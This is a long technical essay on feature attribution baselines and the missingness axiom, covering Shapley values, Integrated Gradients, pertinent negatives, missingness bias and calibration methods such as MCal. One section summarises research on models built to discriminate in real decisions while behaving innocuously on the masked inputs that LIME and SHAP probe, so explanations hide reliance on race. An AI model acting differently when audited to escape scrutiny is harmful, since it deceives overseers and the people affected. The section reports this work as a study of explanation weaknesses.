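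With this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Suppose adding feature i turns a set without a guarantee into one with a guarantee. The larger set must contain an abductive explanation, and that explanation must include i, or the smaller set would already have had the guarantee. So only a relevant feature can change the value. Conversely, if i belongs to an abductive explanation, adding it to the rest of that explanation raises the value from 0 to 1. Adding a feature never lowers the value, so nothing cancels this increase and i's score is nonzero.

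The result is a much stronger guarantee than missingness, but the scores always add up to 1, so they can't be used to tell how large the output is. They are also never negative, so they don't distinguish features that raise the output from features that lower it. In the small model, x1 and x2 both score 1/2, although x1 raises the output above the average and x2 lowers it. The repaired scores also violate the zero reading, since x2 has the value 0 but a nonzero score.

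When the output is a quantity rather than a class, the repair also requires choosing a threshold. Létoffé and colleagues treat two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a tolerance δ. If δ is 0, x1 and x2 are both relevant in the small model. If δ is 2, an output of 0 counts as the same as 2, so fixing x2 at 0 is enough and x1 becomes irrelevant, although it produced the whole output. The repair has a clear advantage when classes are only names. Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that an expected value is not well defined for such classes, but we can always check whether the predicted class stays the same.

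### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim, *PNAS*, 2024) gives a more general result than the counterexamples, which concern particular models. Its theorems apply to methods that are complete (locally accurate) and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. If the class of models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet, using such a method's scores to infer a model's behavior can fail to do better than random guessing.

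With a single feature, completeness alone is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the model outputs 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 2 at the input, x = 1. Any complete method must give the feature a score of 2. One model with these outputs is f = 2x. Another rises to 3 at x = 0.5 and then falls in a straight line through 2 at x = 1. A small increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, but the score is the same for both. If both models are equally likely, using the score to decide whether to increase x is no better than guessing. The full theorems also use linearity to handle several features.

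Despite the theorems, the scores can be informative. If we already know that the model is linear, a score of 2 reveals its slope. The scores can be uninformative when the model could have almost any shape between and beyond the points they depend on. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to practical tasks, such as advising someone how to change a decision or finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature. They recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly to solve it. Here, one more run at x = 1.1 would give 2.2 for the first model and, if the line continues, 1.8 for the second.

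The theorems don't assume missingness, and adding it would not avoid the result, because Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a single baseline already satisfy the baseline reading. In the example, the feature differs from its baseline, so the axiom doesn't apply. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorems don't cover it. Its scores for the two models, 2 and −2, are correct for this question, even though the same method gave x2 the highest score in the small model when x2 was 0.

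## When a zero value carries information

Missingness prevents some false positives. But if a feature counts as mattering whenever changing its value would change the output, missingness can also cause false negatives, as the comparison with non-sensitivity showed. With a baseline of 0, this can happen when the model responds strongly to a value of 0.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give a medical example in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and it predicts a high risk for a patient whose level is 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives her blood sugar a score of zero, although a level of 0 would be fatal. The baseline input has the same blood sugar level, so the model's output there already includes the extra risk, and none is left to attribute.

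Black pixels cause the same problem in images. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients can't highlight the black parts of a killer whale, even if the classifier relies on them to recognise the whale. Any constant-colour baseline hides pixels of its own colour, so a white one would hide the white patches instead. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from the purpose of a baseline, since the method shouldn't highlight missing pixels.

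Izzo, Lipani and colleagues point out in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) that if a feature records whether something is present, a zero baseline gives the feature no contribution when that thing is absent. Suppose a phishing filter adds 3 to the score of any email that doesn't contain the recipient's name. For those emails, the name feature gets an attribution of zero, so a reader of the explanation would not learn that the missing name made the email suspicious.

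An absent symptom can matter as much as a present one. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. A doctor will probably diagnose flu rather than pneumonia. If a model's inputs record each symptom as 1 or 0, an attribution method with a zero baseline can credit only the cough, cold and fever. All three are consistent with either disease, so the explanation omits the evidence that distinguishes flu from pneumonia, which is the absence of sputum and chills.

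### Pertinent negatives

In medicine, the missing sputum and chills are called pertinent negatives. Dhurandhar and colleagues define a pertinent negative as a factor whose absence is necessary for the classification, and a pertinent positive as one whose presence is minimally sufficient for it. Their contrastive explanations method finds both for a neural network. To find pertinent negatives, it searches for a small addition δ to the input x₀ that changes the predicted class, by minimising

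c · L(x₀ + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

L is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, with a lower limit to stop the search from increasing the margin further. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct typical inputs, so the last term penalizes additions that make the input unrealistic. The constants c, β and γ set the terms' relative weights.

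If a bank uses the small model, f = 2·x1 + 3·x2, and approves applicants whose output is at least 3, it rejects an applicant with x = (1, 0, 1), whose output is 2. Changing x2 from 0 to 1 would raise the output to 5 and reverse the decision. So x2 is a pertinent negative for the rejection, even though its Shapley value with a baseline of 0 is zero.

On MNIST, the method explained one handwritten 3 partly by the absence of a short horizontal line at the top that would have made it a 5. Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested the method on a network that rates the fraud risk of invoices. Experts accepted the method's pertinent negatives for 94.7% of 45 invoices and its pertinent positives for 90.3%. For one low-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was a vendor in a high-risk country. The expert agreed that such a vendor would have raised the risk, because the amount was already high.

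This agreement is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness, because the experts judged whether the reasons suited the classification. Adding the pertinent negatives changed the class in every case, which is a better argument for faithfulness. But the algorithm searches for additions that change the class, so this result mainly confirms that the search worked.

Pertinent negatives have no scores, so they can't replace an attribution when someone needs to know how much each feature contributed. The method also needs a definition of which values mean "absent". It uses black for MNIST, and Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest the most common pixel value for colour images. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) object in *What is Missing?* that black pixels can carry meaning in natural photographs, so it may be unclear whether a model relies on the presence of black pixels or on the absence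 of something else.

### Absent concepts in image classifiers

Hesse and colleagues define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. This definition doesn't require a pixel value to represent absence. For example, a network may identify an Irish setter partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout. Standard attributions for a photograph of a setter can't reveal this, because the photograph has no pixels of a spaniel to score.

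Their solution is to also explain the "Irish setter" output on images of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. If a spaniel's snout counts against "Irish setter", its pixels should get negative scores in a photograph of a spaniel. They demonstrated this with a small network that detects whether an image contains a green pixel. For the "no green pixel" output, Integrated Gradients highlighted only pixels of other colours on an image without a green pixel. On an image with a green pixel, it gave that pixel a negative score for the same output.

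For the small model, we could also explain the output at (1, 1, 1). The zero-baseline scores there are (2, 3, 0), so the absence of x2 lowered the output at the original input, (1, 0, 1), by 3. The scores satisfy missingness at both inputs, but we learn the effect of x2's absence only by explaining the input in which x2 is present.

Larger networks also rely on absences. For each channel in the final layer of several ImageNet classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. The patch was either random or chosen because it activated the channel least. In VGG19, the chosen patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches lowered it only to 2.68. In ResNet-50, the chosen patches lowered it from 0.18 to 0.03, and random patches lowered it to 0.16.

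A second experiment shows that overlooking absences can leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a skin-lesion classifier on images in which every benign lesion appeared with a colourful patch and no malignant lesion did. An existing remedy penalises the network during training if the patch gets a high score for the "benign" output. This raised accuracy on images without patches from 51% to 77%. But when the researchers added patches to malignant images, the network recognised only 17% of them, because it still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy.

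Also penalizing the patch's score for the "malignant" output raised these figures to 81% and 43%. The 81% matches the accuracy of a network trained without the bias, but 43% is low enough to suggest that the penalized network still relied somewhat on the patches. The extra attributions roughly doubled the computation required. Hesse and colleagues also warn that attributions can be noisy, so a negative non-target score doesn't prove that the network encodes an absence.

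### Recoding a feature

Whether a feature counts as absent can depend on how someone chose to record it. Suppose x2 is 1 if an applicant has ever repaid a loan. A different database might store u2 = 1 − x2, which is 1 if she has never repaid one. The two codings contain the same information, and the model becomes

f = 2·x1 + 3·(1 − u2)

The applicant's features are now (1, 1, 1) instead of (1, 0, 1), and her output is still 2.

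| Coding | Input | Scores with zeros | Scores with means | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2, has repaid a loan | (1, 0, 1) | 2, 0, 0 | 1, −1.5, 0 | 2, 3, 0 |
| u2, has never repaid a loan | (1, 1, 1) | 2, −3, 0 | 1, −1.5, 0 | 2, −3, 0 |

The zero-baseline scores change from (2, 0, 0) to (2, −3, 0), although neither the applicant nor the model's prediction for her has changed. The difference comes from the baseline, where a zero for x2 describes someone who has never repaid a loan and a zero for u2 describes someone who has. The output at the baseline is therefore 0 in the first coding and 3 in the second. If we also recode the baseline by setting u2 to 1, the scores return to (2, 0, 0).

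The mean baseline is the same point in both codings because the average of u2 is one minus the average of x2. The plain gradient changes sign, as it should, because raising u2 has the opposite effect to raising x2. Under the zero reading of missingness, loan history must score zero in the first coding but can have any score in the second.

Pertinent negatives also depend on the coding. With u2, every feature is already 1, so there is nothing to add and the rejection has no pertinent negative. u2 becomes a pertinent positive, because u2 = 1 is enough for a rejection: with the other two features at 0, the output is 0.

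Grouping categories is another coding choice. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that merging the categories of race, for example into one race and all others, lowered the average SHAP value of race in every setting tested. The researchers trained a new classifier for each grouping, so some of the drop may reflect a real difference in what the models used. The loan history example avoids this complication because recoding doesn't change the model's predictions.

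### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested the effect of coding on neural networks. They trained a network on MNIST with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0. The networks had the same weights. To compensate for the shift m, they changed the constant term of each first-layer neuron from b₁ to

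b₂ = b₁ − w·m

where w is the list of the neuron's weights. The neuron then computes w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + b₁, so the two networks give identical outputs for corresponding images. Their gradients are identical as well. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanations should also be identical, a requirement they call input invariance.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. Gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline failed. Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which was 0 before the shift and −1 after it.

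This solution fails when the shift differs between pixels. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the constant terms as before. The checkerboard then appeared in the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients with either baseline. They also designed a shift to make gradient times input highlight a hand-drawn cat on one of the digits. The cat also appeared in the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and LRP, although the networks' predictions were the same.

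PatternAttribution was the only attribution method that passed all these tests. It is a relative of LRP that takes its reference from the covariance between a neuron's inputs and its output, which doesn't change when a constant is added to the inputs.

The failures of Integrated Gradients are less damaging than the cat example suggests. An all-zero image is black in the first coding and white in the second, so the two explanations compare the image with different baselines. If we shift the baseline by the same amount as the image, the difference xᵢ − bᵢ and the gradients stay the same, so the scores do too. This also works for the checkerboard and the cat. The experiments show that reporting only "a baseline of zeros" doesn't specify the comparison. Sarpong and Commey similarly recommend reporting a heatmap with the assumptions behind it.

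The ambiguity is common because many people standardise their data, rescaling each feature to have an average of 0. Izzo and colleagues note that the zero baseline and the average baseline are then the same. A zero in standardised data means an average value, so treating the feature as absent would be wrong.

### Blank entries in a dataset

Missingness doesn't automatically apply to blank entries in a dataset, even though they are missing in the everyday sense. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), a missing feature is one that the explanation method treats as unknown, whereas a blank is part of the input that the model received.

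Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) explain in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* that decision trees can use blanks directly, by learning at each split whether sending them left or right gives better predictions. They trained such a model on 1,534 stroke patients to predict who would leave hospital with a worse outcome. The hospital measured blood glucose mainly in diabetics, so most blanks belonged to patients with low glucose, and a blank could therefore raise or lower the predicted risk. Staff assessed the level of paralysis in every stroke patient, so blanks there were mostly accidental, and their SHAP values fell in the middle of the range.

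Suppose a tree predicts a risk of 30% for patients with high glucose and 10% for everyone else, including patients whose glucose entry is blank. If one patient in five has high glucose, the average prediction is 14%, so a patient with a blank entry gets a SHAP value of −4 percentage points for glucose. This score is faithful because the tree used the fact that the patient's glucose had not been measured. Setting the score to zero because the entry was missing would create a false negative.

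The presence reading permits the −4 because the feature is present and its value is "blank". The baseline reading would require a zero attribution only if the baseline were also blank.

Replacing blanks with estimates before training avoids the issue but produces a different model. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) compared several ways of filling in blanks with letting XGBoost, a popular tree library, handle them. In most experiments, the Shapley values differed most from those for the complete data when XGBoost handled the blanks. A model trained on blanks may rely on different features, in which case its Shapley values should change, so the larger difference doesn't mean that the explanations were less faithful.

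### Other baselines

If zero is a poor baseline, the mean is an alternative. It gives x2 a score of −1.5 in the small model, so the explanation includes the loan history. But a feature at its mean now scores zero, and the mean may not match any real applicant. For example, an applicant can't have repaid half a loan, so the model has to predict on an input that never occurs.

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several other baselines for images. One of these, the maximum distance baseline, sets each pixel to the allowed value farthest from its current one. For the small model at (1, 0, 1), this baseline is (0, 1, 0), which gives scores of (2, −3, 0). As long as no feature equals its baseline value, this baseline never forces a score to be zero. But it is almost a negative of the input, so it contains a lot of information about the image and can't represent missing information. It also differs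 for each input, which makes it hard to compare the scores of two applicants.

A blurred copy of the image seems a more natural way to represent missing information, but the scores then favour edges and fine detail because blurring hardly changes smooth areas. The middle of a killer whale's black back would stay black and still score close to zero.

Random pixels don't favour any colour, but some will match the image by chance and get low scores. Averaging over many random images reduces this problem. Training images can also serve as a set of baselines, and they are realistic. Both approaches need more computation, and the average over the set can be hard to interpret. Izzo and colleagues add that sampling from the data doesn't let users choose which output to compare the prediction with. In particle physics, however, according to a summary in *FRInGe* (2026), averaging over background events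 gave more meaningful attributions than a zero reference.

Experiments haven't identified a best baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measured how quickly the output for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform random noise did better than most alternatives, but the blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them. As with comprehensiveness, the baseline used in the test can determine which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that when the test replaces a linear model's input pixels with zeros, any ranking that differs from gradient times input scores worse.

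The best baseline also depends on the path between the baseline and the input. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet images using DiffID, a measure based on inserting and deleting pixels, where higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with zeros, 0.272 with means and 0.304 with a blurred image. The paper's own method, which follows a different path, reversed that order, scoring 0.345 with zeros, 0.325 with means and 0.314 with a blurred image.

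People may also reject a correct score because it looks strange. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) proposes learning the baseline from the model. Its evidence against existing baselines includes one that gave a person's capital gain of zero a large positive score for earning over $50,000 a year. The paper calls this abnormal because a gain of zero shouldn't suggest a high income. But the score only means that, on average, the model's output was higher with a gain of zero than with the replacement values. The model might really behave this way, and the score would then be faithful even though the behavior is odd.

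### The neutral baseline

Izzo and colleagues choose the baseline according to how people will use the prediction. They look for a baseline whose output equals the decision threshold, which they call the neutrality value. If a bank rejects applicants whose output is below 3, the neutrality value is 3, and the scores add up to the difference between the applicant's output and 3.

Many inputs usually produce the neutral output, so Izzo and colleagues choose among them by requiring every feature to be equally far along its own distribution. For a probability p, a feature with a positive weight takes the value that a share p of the data falls below, and a feature with a negative or zero weight takes the corresponding value for 1 − p. Raising p from 0 to 1 never lowers the output of a single-layer network, so the algorithm starts at 0 and increases p until the output is close enough to the threshold.

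Suppose the small model's features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The baseline for x1 and x2 is then p, so the output is 2p + 3p = 5p. The output reaches the threshold of 3 when p = 0.6, and the baseline is (0.6, 0.6, 0.4). At (1, 0, 1), the scores are (0.8, −1.8, 0), which add up to −1. They account for the applicant's shortfall of 1 from the threshold and attribute it to x2.

The proof that such a baseline exists requires continuous features, so it does not cover many informative zeros. If x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, both baseline values jump from 0 to 1 at p = 0.5, so the output jumps from 0 to 5 and is never 3.

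For a network with hidden layers, the algorithm copies each hidden neuron once for every neuron it feeds into, so it can treat the network as a collection of single-layer networks. It starts at the output and finds neutral values for the layer below, which then become the targets for the next layer down. Each copy of a neuron in the first hidden layer gets its own baseline. The computation this search requires grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. Izzo and colleagues leave regression, where there may be no decision threshold, to future work.

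They compared the neutral baseline with zeros, averages, samples from the data and a version of the maximum distance baseline. They used 100 synthetic datasets with five independent features and a credit card default dataset with 23 features. As they removed features, only the neutral baseline made the classifier's confidence fall steadily to zero on both kinds of data. This is partly by design, because replacing every feature with a neutral value should bring the predicted probability to 0.5, where the classifier favours neither class.

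In a second test, Izzo and colleagues replaced the most important features with their averages, retrained the model and measured the loss in performance. Samples from the data did best on the synthetic datasets, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit data. They conclude that the two baselines rank features about equally well. The main reason to prefer the neutral baseline is therefore that its scores are measured relative to the decision threshold.

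### When zero means no signal

Cui and Fan (2026) still defend a baseline of zeros in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. They argue that people describe the content of an image relative to a completely black one, just as they describe a car's speed relative to stationary objects. The analogy isn't fully convincing, since people also describe a killer whale as black. Black isn't neutral for the model either. Cui and Fan acknowledge that an object detector still returns boxes and class scores when its input is black, and they use these outputs as the reference for its other predictions.

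The defence is stronger for MNIST, where a black pixel means nobody wrote there. Dhurandhar and colleagues also treat the black background as an absence of signal. A zero baseline then shows how much each part of the written digit contributed. Unlike a pertinent negative, it cannot show that an empty space ruled out a 5.

Zero is also a natural baseline for word counts. A review leaves out most of the model's vocabulary, and an explanation that gave a small score to each absent word would be almost impossible to read. Most readers want to know which words in the review affected the prediction. With a zero baseline, the scores of those words add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the review and for an empty one.

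Tabular data are more difficult because their columns have different meanings. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that they rarely have a neutral reference point. But a baseline can use a different number in each column. A bank could use 0 for missed payments, meaning there were none, and the average for age, since no applicant is 0 years old. For loan history, it could set the baseline of x2 to 1 to compare a rejected applicant with someone who has repaid a loan. Her score for x2 would then be −3 whether the database stored x2 or u2, provided the bank converted the baseline along with the data.

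## How replacing features with zeros distorts the model's output

A baseline can represent absence correctly and still distort the model's output. Even if black meant that nothing was there, a photograph with dozens of black squares would be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output could be close to arbitrary.

Missingness bias is the systematic shift in a model's outputs when stand-in values replace some of the input features. It is different from the missingness axiom, which is a condition on attribution scores. The bias is a property of the model and the stand-in values, and it exists even if nobody computes any scores.

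Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that a photograph shows a flatworm. We divide the photograph into ten patches, only one of which contains the worm. Each patch we black out lowers the probability by 0.05, whatever it contained, because black squares push the output towards "crossword puzzle". Blacking out the worm's patch lowers it by a further 0.4. Occlusion and Shapley values with a black baseline then both give 0.45 to the worm's patch and 0.05 to each of the other nine. The background gets half the credit, and its scores are false positives if "did not matter" means that a patch's content had no bearing on the prediction.

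If one of the background patches had already been black, covering it would have changed nothing, so it would have scored zero, as the baseline reading of missingness requires. The other background patches would have kept their scores of 0.05. The Shapley values would still add up to the change in output, so missingness and local accuracy can both hold exactly without revealing the drift.

The small model, f = 2·x1 + 3·x2, doesn't drift because its formula is the same everywhere. A trained model may be less orderly, since the data constrain it only at inputs that occur. Consider an altered model with an extra term:

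f\* = 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 4·x1·(1 − x3)

x3 always equals x1 in the data, so the extra term is zero and the two models agree on all four inputs. But masking x3 at x = (1, 0, 1) creates the input (1, 0, 0), which never occurs in the data. The small model returns 2 there and the altered model returns 6. With a baseline of 0, the Shapley values change from (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, −2). Feature x2, which is at its baseline, still scores zero, and the scores add up to 2 in both cases.

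### Masked photographs

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the drift on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A convolutional network slides filters across the image and needs a complete picture, so for ResNet-50 they blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the square's content and position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so for ViT-S they deleted the tokens of the masked squares.

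They removed squares in random order, most salient first, or least salient first, using a saliency map from ResNet-50 for both networks. In one example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle after random removal, as a jigsaw puzzle without the least salient squares, and as a cliff dwelling without the most salient ones. ViT-S still classified it as a flatworm in the first two cases, and as a sea slug in the third.

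The same pattern held across the dataset. With half of each image blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S's stayed roughly evenly spread. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to its original ones, as measured by WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least salient squares were blacked out first. Those squares should have contained little that the network needed, which suggests that the masking itself caused the change.

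Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results. Blurring the squares reduced the bias but didn't remove all of the information, since people could still roughly make out the subject of a completely blurred photograph. Larger squares also reduced the bias. The researchers found the bias in several other convolutional networks, including one trained to resist adversarial changes to its input.

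Deleting tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for ViT-S as well, it still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and deleting the tokens reduced the bias further. Deletion also removes the baseline value, so the baseline reading of missingness no longer applies. Deleting the tokens for a killer whale's black back can change the output, and the back can get a nonzero score.

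### The effect on LIME

LIME fits a regression to the model's outputs on many masked copies of an image, 1,000 in these experiments, so any drift in those outputs directly affects the regression. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight masking colours and compared the highest-scoring squares for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. For ViT-S with deleted tokens, they agreed perfectly, but only because deletion doesn't use a colour, so this isn't evidence of faithfulness.

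A second, more informative experiment removed the highest-scoring squares and counted how often the prediction changed. This test is close to comprehensiveness, which relies on the same masking. Each network was tested with four rankings: its own LIME explanation, one from an identical network trained with a different random seed, one from the other kind of network, and a random ranking. For ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, because the black squares did so much damage that it hardly mattered which squares they covered. For ViT-S, its own explanation changed the predictions most often, the one from the ViT-S trained with a different seed came second, and the other two had little effect.

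The ViT-S result has a weakness because the test deletes tokens, just as LIME did to produce the explanation. But an explanation made by deleting tokens from the twin network did worse, so the shared method can't account for the whole advantage. On ResNet-50, LIME's ranking looked no better than chance, but so would a faithful ranking, so the result casts doubt on the test as well as on LIME.

### Measuring the drift

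In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Shailesh Sridhar, Anton Xue and Eric Wong study this problem in medical models. Their main example is a vision transformer that detects brain tumors in scans. It predicts "tumor" for the complete scan and when only part of the relevant region is masked, but "healthy" when they black out irrelevant regions, although the tumor is still visible. An attribution method that relied on these outputs would count the irrelevant regions as evidence of a tumor.

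To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class before and after masking:

bias = Σₖ qₖ · ln(qₖ / pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class k, and qₖ is the same share for masked inputs. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is 0 if the shares are the same. If a model labels half of the complete scans "tumor" but only 10% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37.

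The measure can be too low because it compares only totals. If predictions were split evenly between "tumor" and "healthy" and masking flipped every one, the totals would stay the same and the bias would be 0. The measure can also be too high, because a random mask sometimes covers the tumor, and a model that then answers "healthy" is responding sensibly to what remains. Sridhar and colleagues partly answer this objection. They found that the skew towards "healthy" persisted when they left the central patches unmasked, where tumors are most likely.

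### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model as it is and adjusts its outputs. A classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, before converting these numbers into probabilities. MCal transforms the list of logits z by

R(z) = W·z + b

where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. With four classes, as in the brain-scan data, that makes 20 numbers to fit. The training examples are pairs of a complete input and a masked copy, and MCal learns to recover the model's prediction for the complete input from its logits for the masked one. The fitting problem is convex, so any minimum it reaches is a global one, and runs took five seconds or less. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, the researchers recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate.

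They tested MCal on three image datasets with a vision transformer, on two sets of medical exam questions with the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on three tabular datasets with XGBoost. MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.0088 on one of the image datasets, and from 0.102 to about 0.00002 on one of the tabular datasets. Fine-tuning on masked inputs didn't reduce the bias that far on any of the three tabular datasets. Fine-tuning did best on the brain scans, at 0.00067, but left much more bias on the two sets of exam questions, 0.170 and 0.152. They plotted accuracy for one dataset of each type, and in all three MCal kept the model's accuracy about the same or improved it at every masking rate.

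Changes to the architecture did surprisingly little to reduce the bias. On the image dataset where MCal lowered it to 0.0088, a version of the transformer that ignores masked patches, modelled on the work of Jain and colleagues, lowered it only to 0.150. XGBoost can accept missing values directly, but using this option increased the bias on two of the three tabular datasets. This may be because trees trained on data with few missing values have little chance to learn which branch to send them down.

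In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that models give unreliable probabilities for the altered inputs that explanation methods create. Their method, ReCalX, rescales the model's confidence according to how much of the input has been altered. This rescaling doesn't change which class ranks first, so it can't undo a shift towards "healthy". Ordinary temperature scaling, the simplest version of this approach, left the bias almost unchanged in the MCal experiments. ReCalX can still help attribution methods that use probabilities, and it adds only milliseconds to each explanation.

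### Whether the corrected model still explains the original

MCal produces a corrected classifier that differs from the original. If a hospital makes diagnoses with the original classifier but explains them with the corrected one, the explanations describe a different model from the one that made the diagnoses. Using the corrected classifier for both avoids this problem.

One argument for accepting it anyway is that a single correction takes only the original model's logits as input. A feature that never affects those logits can't affect the corrected ones, so the correction doesn't introduce reliance on new features. A feature at its baseline value also still scores zero, because masking it doesn't change the logits.

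Neither guarantee survives if there is a separate correction for each masking rate. Many brain scans have black borders, and Sridhar and colleagues count a patch as masked even if it was black to begin with. Suppose the correction for one masked patch adds 0.2 to the "tumor" logit and the correction for two adds 0.5. Masking a second patch that was already black doesn't change the picture, but it raises the corrected logit by 0.3, and the patch can get a nonzero score. The version that reduces the bias more can therefore violate the baseline reading of missingness. (For their tests of LIME and SHAP on brain scans, they used a single correction.)

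In those tests, the corrected model did better on sufficiency, the loss of confidence when the model keeps only the highest-scoring features. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because MCal learns to reproduce the model's original prediction from a masked input. That is close to what sufficiency measures, so even a random ranking of features would probably score better with MCal. The researchers also applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini on selected exam questions. In one question, the word "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained importance, which makes medical sense, but they acknowledge that the result needs expert review and further tests of faithfulness.

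Suppose a correction lowered the output of the altered model f\* at (1, 0, 0) from 6 to 2. The scores at (1, 0, 1) would then be (2, 0, 0) instead of (4, 0, −2). They would better describe the model's behavior on real applicants, since x3 never affects a real prediction. But f\* does return 6 at (1, 0, 0), so the corrected scores explain it only if its behavior outside the data doesn't matter. A bank would want to know about that output if it might one day receive such an application, perhaps after changing how it records x3.

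### Models that treat masked inputs differently

Someone can also exploit the difference between real and masked inputs to hide a model's discrimination. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, studied models that discriminate in their real decisions but behave innocuously on the artificial inputs that explanation methods create. The explanations mostly reflected the innocuous behavior. For one defendant in a dataset on reoffending, LIME's score for race went from −0.42 to 0, although race still determined the decision.

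SHAP was harder to mislead, which Slack and colleagues attribute to local accuracy. This property tends to spread credit over several features when no single feature accounts for the prediction. In the SHAP experiments, the altered models matched the original discriminatory decisions in only 75% to 91% of held-out cases, depending on the dataset.

None of this breaks an axiom, because Shapley values satisfy their axioms for any value function, even one like this that consists mostly of outputs for masked inputs. Missingness can only require scores to be zero, so a zero for race is consistent with every interpretation of Missingness. That zero is still a false negative if a feature counts as important when the model's real decisions depend on it.

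### Training on masked inputs

Deliberate deception is rare, but an ordinary model's outputs for masked inputs can also have little to do with what it learned. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) agree with defenders of masking that if replacing a feature changes a trained model's output, the replacement caused the change. They also accept that asking what would have happened if the masked input had been familiar is asking about a different model. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, while its output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on things such as the random numbers used to initialise the network.

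The small model and f\* could be two training runs on the same data with different random seeds. Both are right on every input that occurs, but x3's score is 0 for one and −2 for the other.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text, using the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They used accuracy on the resulting text as a sign of how familiar it was to the model. Accuracy was highest when they hid words from the model's attention, which is the counterpart of deleting image tokens, or replaced them with a special mask token. Replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points compared with using the mask token. Cutting words out of the text, which also shifts the positions of the words that follow, lowered it by up to 4.72 points compared with hiding them.

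Hase and colleagues' main proposal is to add a masked copy of every example during training, with the same label and only 5% to 50% of the words left. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the ways of removing words. Comprehensiveness often got worse, by as much as 24 points. They don't regard this as a loss, because an unfamiliar input can push a standard model's confidence close to 0 or 1 for reasons unrelated to the missing words, which makes it easier to score well on the metric.

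Training on masked inputs also fixed the problem in ResNet-50. After Jain and colleagues retrained it with half of the squares blacked out, its own LIME explanation clearly beat the other three. Retraining made little difference to ViT-S, which suggests that deleting tokens had not distorted its output much before retraining.

Retraining has drawbacks beyond the extra computation. If the retrained network is used only for testing, conclusions about it may not hold for the original, so the method works best if the organisation deploys the retrained model. Masking with a value that also occurs in real data creates another problem. Suppose we train the small model on its four inputs plus a copy of each with x2 set to 0, keeping the original outputs as labels. The input (1, 0, 1) now appears three times, twice with the label 2 and once, as the masked copy of (1, 1, 1), with the label 5. A flexible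 model that minimises squared error will return the average, 3. A bank that approves applicants with an output of 3 or more would now accept someone whose output should be 2. A special mask token avoids this conflict because no real input contains it.

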